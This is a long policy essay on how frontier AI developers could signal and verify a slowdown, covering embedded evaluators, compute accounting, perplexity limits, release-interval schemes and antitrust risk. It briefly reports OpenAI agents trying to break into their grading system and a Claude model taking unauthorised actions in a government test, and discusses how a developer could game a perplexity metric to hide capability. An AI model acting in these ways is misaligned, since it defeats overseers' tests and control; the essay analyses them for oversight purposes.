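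**Stock-market plans** give companies reasons both to call for restraint and to avoid it. Martin notes in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares at valuations above a trillion dollars, so they had a strong incentive not to alarm investors by slowing down. AI stocks fell after the September calls for restraint. But a reputation for safety may attract investors and staff.

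Anthropic's call for pacing does not seem to have hurt it much in the market. Two months later it raised more than $81 billion at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, the largest share launch on record (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #86*). Investors may have doubted that the company would slow down, or they may have expected it to prosper anyway. Grech wrote that the essay was "costing Dario Amodei everything" while Musk's endorsement, "Dario is right", cost nothing. Given how much Anthropic raised, the claim about Musk has held up better than the claim about Amodei.

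Altman decided not to list OpenAI's shares in 2026, saying the company had too much safety work to do. This is somewhat better evidence because it postpones a large payment, but outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI would have been ready to sell shares that year anyway.

**A need to rest** is the motive behind the "strategic retreat" reading. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research*, reprinted from The Conversation, suggests that a pause might help the leading companies in several ways:

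- It could put off stricter laws, such as Senator Bernie Sanders' bill to ban artificial superintelligence.
- Expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could stop DeepSeek, Alibaba and smaller companies from catching up.
- The companies could concentrate on profits and recover some of the enormous sums they have spent.
- They could present a plateau in their models' performance, caused by shortages of data or data centres, as a choice made for safety.

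The last of these was testable, and it looks weak now that frontier models have kept improving quickly through the autumn. The others are harder to dismiss. But the article mostly lists benefits, and nearly every policy benefits somebody. To show that a benefit was the motive, a critic would need to find a case where safety and profit required different actions and see which the company chose.

A shortage of chips is harder to rule out than a plateau as the real reason for a delay. A company that can't get enough chips for its next training run has little to lose by announcing a delay. The company can best answer this suspicion by showing that it has the chips and that they are idle.

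### Promises withdrawn

A company's record can damage the credibility of its signals more than any theory about its motives. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It argued that stopping while "less careful actors" continued might make the world less safe, according to FoxxeLabs' *AI Safety Alliance Fractures as Companies Abandon Safety Commitments Under Competitive Pressure*.

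In the assurance game, a trustworthy side could honestly give that reason, but an untrustworthy side would give it too, so the explanation does little to restore trust. The change also showed that the original promise had only weakly constrained Anthropic, because the company could rewrite the policy itself.

After a company withdraws a promise, its next signal must be harder to fake to be believed, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose that, under this kind of pressure, 30% of trustworthy companies and 60% of untrustworthy ones would withdraw a promise to pause. Seeing a company withdraw then lowers the probability that it is trustworthy from 40% to 25%. To meet the two-thirds standard, its next signal must be one that at most one in six untrustworthy companies could imitate, instead of one in three.

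Anthropic's promises had been disputed before. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* accuses the company of releasing Claude 4 Opus in 2025 without meeting a requirement it had set in 2023. Anthropic had disclosed the change, but in a marked-up document that few people were likely to read. *What could be more topical on the EAF* argues that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier, which it then did with Claude 3 Opus and later models. An impression is even easier to abandon than a written policy, because the two sides can disagree about whether the company ever made a promise.

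Other companies have similar records. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses of their models but gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. The institute's founder, Max Tegmark, told Axios, "Boy oh boy has that changed" (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). In 2023, Musk signed an open letter calling for a pause and also launched xAI.

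Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, summarises a model in which companies race towards a disaster and each is unsure whether the others are rational enough to stop. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels, companies may either stop at once or race until disaster, and when trust is high, rational companies are very unlikely to race for ever. If the model is roughly right, a broken promise could do more than damage a company's reputation. It could also make it harder for any later signal to work, even one from another company.

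### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's share launch, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised a public statement attacking the company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accuses it of racing to build self-improving AI even though the company itself warns that such AI could escape human control. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, Tegmark, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible.

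Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the organisers made three charges against Anthropic. They said that it warns the public about recursive self-improvement but presents it to investors as an advantage, that it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The first charge, if accurate, is the most damaging to Anthropic as a possible first mover, because self-improvement is the work a slowdown would most need to restrain.

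In one respect, the statement shows an audience cost, because a company broke its word and prominent people publicly punished it. But the punishment didn't prevent a record share launch, so it may not deter anyone. The signatories single out Anthropic because it "uniquely portrays itself" as an AI safety company, although they say its rivals are racing too. Other companies could conclude that it is safest to make no safety promises. Some signatories also have interests of their own, including a co-founder of xAI and a co-founder of Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models. Readers who discount Amodei's motives have the same reason to discount theirs.

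Anthropic had faced similar charges in September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". A spokesperson replied that Anthropic had some of the industry's strongest safeguards and had always been open about the risks. The company also pointed to its Responsible Scaling Policy (City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*), which was poor evidence given what it had removed from that policy in February.

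Amodei's October reply was stronger because it cited steps the company had already taken, such as holding back its Mythos model for four months. Cynics may still ask why Anthropic released its Fable model at all if Mythos is so dangerous. The business analyst Ben Thompson raises that question in Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, though he finds the company's conduct understandable. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for legislation and described voluntary steps Anthropic had taken towards them. This at least addresses Sacks's complaint that the companies were waiting for the government.

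The table applies the tests of cost and fakeability to signals that companies have sent or could send. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Signal | Cost to the sender | Ease of faking | Most likely hostile reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling for everyone to slow down | Almost none | Very easy | It wants regulatory capture or good publicity |
| Promising to pause, in a policy the company can amend | Some reputation if it withdraws | Easy | It will drop the promise when the promise starts to hurt |
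| Supporting a binding law | The cost of complying, which rivals share | Fairly easy, because it can lobby for a weaker version in private | It wants to burden small competitors or replace stricter laws |
| Publishing safety tests | Staff time and some embarrassment | Moderate, because it chooses what to publish | It is advertising how powerful its models are |
| Pausing training after a security failure | A few weeks of progress | Easy, because a reckless company might need to pause too | It is only making repairs |
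| Holding back a finished model | Lost revenue and perhaps market share | Moderate, because outsiders can't see when the model was ready | The model wasn't ready, or the company lacked the chips to serve it |
| Postponing a share launch | Delayed access to money | Moderate | It expected a poor price |
| Admitting outside evaluators | Staff time, and a risk of leaks and bad publicity | Hard if they can publish freely, easy if they can't | It chose friendly evaluators and is still racing |
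| Leaving available chips idle for an announced period | Lost progress and part of its lead | Hard if an outsider can check | It is helping China, or preparing to sprint later |

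## Can rivals tell whether an AI developer has slowed down?

Idle chips are a convincing signal only if somebody outside the company can check that they are idle. A rival needs to know what has slowed, who can confirm it, and whether hidden work is continuing elsewhere. The last is usually the hardest to find out. If a company postpones a training run from 1 March to 22 March, an auditor can inspect its main data centre and confirm that no large run took place there. But the company may have rented chips at another site, or its researchers may have spent the three weeks finding a better way to train models.

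### What outsiders can see

Frontier AI needs a lot of buildings, electricity and specialised chips, which are hard to hide. Satellites can photograph a data centre under construction, power companies know how much electricity it draws, and only a few firms make the most advanced chips. Analysts can use such evidence to estimate that China has much less computing capacity than the United States. This evidence is a better guide to how fast a developer could go than to its actual pace.

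| Sign | What an outsider can learn | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre construction | How much capacity a developer will soon have | It reflects decisions from a year or more ago |
| Power use | How hard a site is working | Training and serving customers both use a lot of power |
| Chip purchases | The most computing a developer could do | Developers also rent chips, and buy them to serve customers |
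| Model releases | What the public can use | Unreleased models may be far ahead |
| Hiring | Which kinds of work are growing | AI systems do more and more of the research |
| Publications | What a developer is willing to reveal | Silence could mean less research or more secrecy |

Anthropic also has to publish regular accounts now that it has sold shares to the public, and it could face lawsuits if it misled investors about a training halt. This makes its statements slightly more credible than a private company's. But accounts are published weeks after the period they cover, and they may not separate training from other computing costs.

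Model releases are poor evidence of a developer's pace, although they get the most attention. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces OpenAI figures that show a clear gap between an internal model and GPT-6.2, the strongest model OpenAI had released. Suppose a company's internal models are six months ahead of its public ones, and it postpones its next release by three months. The public sees a delay, but development hasn't slowed, and the internal lead has grown to nine months. The company's staff can also use the unreleased model to help build its successor.

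A rival could also make the opposite mistake. If the same company stopped training but spent the next six months releasing models it had already finished, a rival that watched only releases would see no restraint to reciprocate.

### What they can't see

The same chips can train a model or run one for customers. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and uses 50,000 to serve customers, 30,000 to train its next model and 20,000 to run research experiments. If it stopped training and switched off those 30,000 chips, its power use would fall noticeably. But if it used them to serve more customers instead, its power use would hardly change, and to rivals it would look much like a company that was still training.

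A developer can also quickly move the chips back to improving its models. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) use "compute overhang" to mean capacity that a developer has diverted from this work but could return to it, causing a burst of progress.

Better training methods are harder still to observe. Epoch AI points out in explaining its capability index that better software lets developers reach the same capability with less computing. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given capability every year, a company that stops training for six months but continues its research could restart with methods that make each chip 41% more effective. Larsen and colleagues also warn that somebody could leak or steal these unused methods, which would speed up other developers.

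AI systems that do research make a slowdown harder to verify. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, attributes the faster progress since the summer mainly to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. An AI agent that designs experiments uses chips much as one that writes software for a customer does. In the earlier invented example, Company A promised that for 30 days none of its AI systems would work on designing their successors. Counting chips would reveal almost nothing about whether A had kept that promise, so an auditor would have to read what A's staff had asked the systems to do.

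### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access inside an AI company. Amodei calls embedding evaluators "the key step" for verifying any promise to pace development, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to the idea in September 2026. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that the company began giving this access in October to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models.

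Earlier reviews relied more on what the company provided. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, its nonpublic evidence consisted of existing internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. Embedded evaluators can also watch models develop during training and follow the decisions behind them, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). They might therefore notice that a postponed training run had started under another name, which a reviewer working from documents could easily miss.

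Under the arrangement described in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. METR publishes its own assessments. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories that it set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what is missing.

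These terms would make it hard for Anthropic to suppress an unwelcome verdict, but a competitor may still learn little about Anthropic's pace. Anthropic's examples of what it can't share publicly include computing and training information, which a competitor would most want to see. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy lawyer whom Mowshowitz quotes, suspects that the unredacted version of a METR report on Anthropic contains a measure of its training progress. Calvin has no inside information, but his suspicion illustrates how an evaluator could know whether a company had slowed down and still be unable to publish the best evidence.

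Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small, too close to Anthropic and too dependent on its permission. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic can also end METR's access at any time, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator.

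If METR were a regulator, Anthropic's power to revoke its access would be a serious weakness. That power matters less when the access is meant as a signal to rivals, because they would notice if Anthropic expelled METR and could draw their own conclusions. The team's small size seems a bigger problem, since six people can't follow everything a large company and its AI agents do.

Nobody has settled who should pay for this work. Anthropic accepts that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. But its partner Accenture is a consulting firm that helps businesses use AI, so it has a commercial interest in the industry. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, which should give it some financial independence. METR also reported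 that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but evaluators with deeper access will be more attractive targets.

Anthropic is also in early talks with Hugging Face, which would have credibility as a critic because one of its co-founders signed the November statement against Anthropic. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026)). Repeatable tests would especially help a suspicious competitor, which could ask a second evaluator to rerun them.

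An American competitor would probably believe a clear statement from METR, an American nonprofit evaluator, that a training run had not started. It would have more reason to believe the statement if the same evaluators worked inside both companies, because covering for one would lose them the trust of the other. Apollo Research, another evaluator, has announced a pilot towards embedded evaluation with OpenAI, so this arrangement may become possible. The Chinese government has much less reason to trust an American nonprofit, and the US government would be just as suspicious of a Chinese institute's report on DeepSeek. Neither evaluator could rule out a secret government project at another site.

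### Counting chips and checking what they do

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, has designed a system that a foreign state might trust. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit how much computing anyone can use to train a model. The limit is in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs.

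The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. It would have to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and smaller ones would be free of controls. This is much stricter than a slowdown, since DeepSeek's R1 model, released in early 2025, already took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But governments could use the same method to check a milder limit:

1. Intelligence agencies and police locate existing chips, using sales records, compulsory reports, power consumption and inspections.
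2. The coalition tracks new chips from the few companies that make them, so that nobody can smuggle them out of the system.
3. Owners keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility.
4. Inspectors with continuing physical access check whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later do some of this work.

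Sixteen hidden H100 chips would take roughly four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming each can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and averages half that during training. They could reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP in about two weeks. A company with 100,000 such chips would need less than six hours to reach the higher threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors therefore have to watch large sites continuously, because a weekly visit could miss an entire prohibited run.

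Telling training from ordinary use is also difficult. In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns from an enormous collection of text, and thousands of chips must constantly combine their results. Answering a customer's question takes far fewer chips, so the traffic between chips can reveal a large pretraining run. Reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for outputs that score well, is harder to recognise because the model spends much of it attempting tasks, which looks much like serving customers.

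Compute accounting is meant to solve this by comparing a developer's total capacity with what the developer says its chips did. The invented company above would now claim that 80,000 of its 100,000 chips are serving customers and 20,000 are running experiments. An auditor could estimate from customer traffic how many chips the company needed to serve its customers. But if that estimate could be wrong by 10%, 8,000 chips might still be training. Those chips could continue the old 30,000-chip programme at just over a quarter of its former speed, so an eight-week run would take 30 weeks. An imperfect account can therefore be good evidence that training has slowed a lot, but not that it has stopped completely.

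Better methods can also undermine any limit on computing, because they will make models trained with the same 10²⁴ FLOP more capable over time. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict some AI research by law. Inspectors would find this research much harder to check than computing, since a few researchers can work out an idea without a data centre.

Foreign states would probably find this kind of inspection the most convincing, because they could send their own inspectors. Scher and colleagues give special weight to independent checks by the United States and China for this reason. Chip-based devices would be less convincing at first, because Beijing would have to trust that American hardware was reporting accurately, unless Chinese engineers could examine the design. An independent auditor's verdict might satisfy a domestic competitor.

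But all this requires a treaty, which a unilateral first mover doesn't have. A company could still invite foreign inspectors, as Velikhov invited American seismologists to Kazakhstan. But a visit to a data centre might reveal much more about American AI than a seismometer near a test site revealed about Soviet weapons, so Washington would probably stop a company from letting Chinese engineers in.

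### Whistleblowers and spies

A secret training programme needs people who know about it, and one of them may talk. Suppose a company that claims to have paused would need 50 staff to continue in secret, and each has an independent 2% chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one would do so is 64%. If a rival initially thought there was a 40% chance that the company was cheating, it should lower that estimate to about 20% if no one exposed it.

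If AI systems do most of the secret work and only ten people know about it, the chance of exposure falls to 18%. The rival's suspicion then falls only to 35% when no one speaks up. Automated research may therefore make whistleblowers less useful at the stage when rivals most need them. The calculation also treats employees' decisions as independent, when in reality a loyal team may all keep quiet.

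A competitor would probably believe an employee who produced documents. Even without documents, it might hear rumours, since the social ties that Gyges worries about also connect people at rival American companies. Foreign governments can read leaks from American companies too. Washington would be less reassured by the silence of Chinese staff, because an engineer who exposed a state-backed project in China would risk much more than a job.

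Governments tend to trust their own intelligence services more than somebody else's auditor. Spies also don't need the company's cooperation, so they could look for a second site or a hidden cluster that an embedded evaluator would never see. Scher and colleagues include spies and whistleblowers in their plan, alongside inspections. But an intelligence service can't easily publish its evidence without exposing its sources, and companies don't have intelligence services. Intelligence might therefore convince a president that a rival had slowed down without convincing the AI companies in the president's own country.

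Intelligence officers also have an incentive to be suspicious, because missing a secret project would be worse for them than raising a false alarm. So they are likely to be better at finding violations than at reassuring anyone that there are none.

### A common yardstick

OpenAI's leaders have proposed measuring the progress of the models themselves. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that there should be "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed this as a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

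They suggest measuring perplexity, which makes the proposal more definite than Downes acknowledges. Pachocki (2026) had put forward this measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Perplexity measures how well the model then predicts text it has never seen.

If a model predicts a text of three tokens and gives the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product of those probabilities is 1/64. The model's perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4, so its predictions are as uncertain on average as a choice among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. With natural logarithms, the two models' losses are 1.39 and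 0.69, and lower is better.

OpenAI runs its test on internal computer code that it keeps out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when models began solving open mathematical problems, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Pachocki expects the next new capabilities to appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Under the proposal, developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone.

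*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), found that the loss in OpenAI's data fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. At the new rate, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months, compared with almost three years at the old one. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the apparent acceleration comes from how OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the test uses little data. If the acceleration is real, it is a good argument for publishing the loss figures, because outsiders could not have measured it themselves.

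Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December, writing that he was "responding in kind". This was the kind of reciprocation Osgood wanted, although the companies were exchanging information and neither was slowing down. Each company tests its models on its own code, so rivals can compare how steeply the curves fall but not the scores themselves.

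In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit, most importantly that it leaves out reinforcement learning. The table compares several models' loss with their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index. The figures come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article.

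| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | almost the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 is more capable by 12 points. A rival who saw only the loss of OpenAI's models could have thought they had almost stopped improving.

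Developers could also manipulate the number. Larsen and colleagues point out that a model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text that contained one. An auditor would catch that easily, but a developer could be subtler. It could train a model to give a probability of one in a million to tokens that make up one in every 200. That would raise the model's loss by about 0.07, enough to make a model in Pachocki's next window look like one at 0.76. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would need to read the training methods and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities the developer had hidden.

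Kaplan's remaining objection is that a perplexity limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". A model that learns from rewards may learn to get them by cheating. In the Hugging Face incident, according to Amodei, OpenAI's agents tried to break into the system that was grading them.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among open-weight models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If this also holds for the leading closed models, which is far from certain, a strict limit could cut the speed of progress by about half at most. The effect might be smaller, because developers who couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into everything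 else.

Larsen and colleagues still support a perplexity limit, partly because developers could strengthen an imperfect standard later. They think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test for all the companies, which would make their scores comparable. But The Rupture Brief points out that neither of OpenAI's November essays provides for outside checks. This omission is strange because Pachocki (2026) had suggested in September, in *An Alien Mind*, that auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce safety standards.

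Kaplan prefers to combine several measures: general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to what people fear, and the last would help reveal self-improvement that chip counts miss. They are also easier to dispute, since two honest evaluators could disagree about how much an AI system had sped up a research team. Kaplan would have embedded evaluators and independent testers check the results, so a competitor's trust in the results would depend largely on its trust in those evaluators and testers. A foreign government would want to run the tests itself, which would require access to unreleased models.

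Even an agreed measure of AI progress, honestly reported, could not show whether a company had stopped training or was keeping its latest model secret, because the company would report no new model in either case. Rivals would need somebody inside the company to tell them which it was.

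## Which first steps are small and reversible enough to start with?

Since rivals can't confirm a slowdown without help from inside the company, a first mover probably shouldn't open with its largest sacrifice. It can start with cheaper steps that make later ones easier to check. Five criteria are useful for comparing the options:

- cost to the sender, meaning what the company gives up even if every rival does the same;
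- ease of observation, meaning how well a rival can tell that the company has taken the step;
- ease of reversal, meaning how quickly the company can return to its old practice and how much it recovers when it does;
- loss if not matched, meaning how far the company falls behind rivals who carry on as before;
- information conveyed, meaning how much the step should change a rival's mind about whether the company is trustworthy.

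No step does well on all five criteria, because an untrustworthy company can easily imitate a step that requires almost no sacrifice. The table gives rough judgements of five possible steps, based on a 14-day wait (the length Anthropic chose for its own), a three-week training delay, and a two-week increase in the release interval.

| First step | Cost to the sender | Ease of observation | Ease of reversal | Loss if not matched | Information conveyed |
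|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing incident reports | Staff time and embarrassment | Easy for published reports, hard for missing ones | The company can stop, but can't recall old reports | Almost none | Little, since a racer can do it too |
| Admitting outside evaluators | Staff time and a risk of leaks | Easy | Quick, but everyone would notice | Very small | Moderate if they can publish freely |
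| Waiting before using a new model for AI research | Slower research for 14 days | Hard without an insider | Immediate, but the lost time is gone | About three to 11 days | Fairly high if an evaluator confirms it |
| Delaying one training run | A later model and perhaps idle chips | Fairly easy for an auditor | Immediate, but the lost time is gone | Up to three weeks | High if the chips are available and idle |
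| Lengthening the interval between releases | Delayed sales | Very easy | Immediate | Customers, but little research progress | Low, since development can continue |

Incident reports are the safest of these steps. Other companies can learn from them, and publishing them gives up almost none of a company's lead. But a company can report every accident without slowing its AI development.

Evaluators are more useful, mainly because they let others observe the later steps. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors have an effect only because government penalties back them. But a first mover needs evaluators only to witness what it does, which they can do without the power to impose fines.

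The wait before using a new model for research is the step aimed most directly at recursive self-improvement. The more the new model would help, the more time the company loses by waiting. If researchers work *k* times as fast with the new model as with the old one, a company that waits 14 days loses 14(1 − 1/*k*) of them, because its researchers could have done the same work in 14/*k* days with the new model. The loss is about three days if the new model makes researchers 30% faster, seven if it doubles their speed, and about 11 if it makes them five times as fast. The same promise therefore becomes a bigger sacrifice as AI takes over more of the research.

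Delaying a training run is a bigger sacrifice, but Anthropic's experience in the summer of 2026 suggests that a company can survive it. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which its Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a British government cybersecurity test. The company still went ahead with its share launch. But this pause, like OpenAI's two-week one, followed security incidents. A delay not prompted by an incident would be better evidence of restraint.

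A sensible first mover might therefore admit evaluators and publish incident reports, then adopt the waiting period, and delay a training run only if someone responds. Its sacrifices would grow in the way Osgood recommended, and evaluators would already be in place to observe the first large one.

### Lengthening the interval a little each round

Release dates are poor evidence of how fast a company is developing AI, but anyone can check them. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* (nelsondp, LessWrong, 2026) proposes a phased slowdown based on them. Companies would agree on a minimum time that each must wait between its own frontier releases. Only the first public release of a model above an agreed level of capability or computing would count, so minor updates could continue.

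In nelsondp's example, every company delays its next release by two weeks. The minimum interval then grows by another two weeks after each qualifying release, until it reaches a ceiling of perhaps 12 or 24 weeks. The companies spend the extra time on safety tests and outside review. If one of them defects, the others can shorten their intervals again.

The next table starts from a six-week interval, the slower end of nelsondp's estimate of the current pace, and uses the 12-week ceiling.

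| Release | Interval before it | Week of release | Week without the scheme | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 weeks | 8 | 6 | 2 weeks |
| Second | 10 weeks | 18 | 12 | 6 weeks |
| Third | 12 weeks | 30 | 18 | 12 weeks |
| Fourth | 12 weeks | 42 | 24 | 18 weeks |

If all the companies follow the schedule, none of them falls behind the others by slowing down. This avoids the first mover's risk, as do the phased cuts in nuclear arms treaties, which nelsondp uses as a model. A company that followed the schedule alone would lose only two weeks in the first round, but its fourth release would be 18 weeks late. It could reasonably try one round alone, and perhaps two, but not the whole scheme.

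According to nelsondp, the scheme may appeal to Chinese companies because they are already months behind and a few more weeks would matter less to them. But they would gain more by refusing to join while the American companies slowed down. If development slowed as much as releases did, an 18-week delay would use up more than half of a seven-month American lead.

If development didn't slow, the companies' unreleased models would move further ahead of their public ones. Combining the longer interval with a wait before using new models for research would at least make the unreleased models less useful. Companies might also design models that fall just below the agreed level and call them minor updates.

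### A pledge that waits for other signatures

Researchers might also be able to slow AI development without their employers' consent. In May 2026, an AI safety supporter proposed a pledge in which researchers would promise to stop advancing AI capabilities for a set number of months, but only if enough of their peers at all the frontier companies promised the same. They could take leave, walk out, or keep working but do only safety research. The proposal was partly inspired by biologists who voluntarily stopped trying to create "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image molecules, because they couldn't rule out a catastrophe.

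A survey would first ask researchers what conditions they would accept. A website would then show how many people had signed at each company, without naming the companies. The suggested companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

A pledge that takes effect only once enough others have signed removes most of the risk of going first, because nobody has to stop until the others are ready. In the assurance game, someone who prefers mutual restraint can sign even if they think the others will probably refuse. If too few sign, the race continues as it would have anyway.

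Signing carries some risk, however. An employer might find out who has signed. Once the pledge takes effect, researchers who walk out could lose their jobs, and Chinese researchers might face worse. Researchers on some American work visas who lost their jobs would have 60 days to find a new sponsor.

The condition also gives every company's staff a veto. If each of the seven has a 70% chance of reaching its quota, and the chances are independent, there is only an 8% chance that all seven will. Leaving out the two Chinese companies raises this to 17%, but then the pledge stops nobody in China. A long halt would also have to include the companies just behind the leaders, because they could catch up within months. As AI does more of the research, a walkout by humans will slow progress less.

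Even an unsuccessful pledge could be informative, since a large count would show that many researchers were willing to risk their careers. A small count would be harder to interpret, because it could result from either fear of exposure or indifference.

### What antitrust law allows

The phased slowdown wouldn't really need government involvement, nelsondp suggests, but American companies that agreed to it could be breaking the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, a test called the rule of reason. But they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal *per se*, meaning that the companies aren't allowed to justify them. Agreements among competitors to limit output are a standard example.

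In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, published in the law and national security outlet Lawfare, Felstead (2026) warns that a court could put a joint pause in this category. Even under the rule of reason, a court might not accept safety as a justification. A society of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. A company that loses such a case can owe three times the damages, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government decides not to.

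Section 1 applies only to agreements, so a company that slows down by itself raises little concern. Matching a rival's restraint isn't automatically illegal either. In *Brooke Group* (1993), the Supreme Court described how a few large firms can keep prices high just by watching one another, and called this process "not in itself unlawful". By the same reasoning, it wouldn't in itself be unlawful for Company B to see that Company A had delayed a training run and independently decide to delay its own. Felstead thinks a pause by one company would be lawful but accomplish little. Osgood's strategy falls between a lone pause and an agreement, because each side makes its own decision after seeing what the other has done.

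The invitation to respond is riskier, because courts can infer an agreement from how companies behave. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), the manager of a cinema chain sent eight film distributors a letter that named all eight and asked them to restrict cheap screenings. They largely complied. The Supreme Court found a conspiracy without direct proof that the distributors had agreed with one another, because each knew the plan depended on joint action and took part in it.

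An offer of mutual restraint can cause legal trouble even if nobody accepts it. In 2004, the head of Valassis, which produced newspaper coupon inserts, told investors how the company proposed to end a price war with its only rival, and said Valassis would resume it if the rival didn't reciprocate. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treated this as an invitation to collude, and Valassis settled the case in 2006. An offer to pause AI development on the condition that a rival does the same would have an uncomfortably similar structure.

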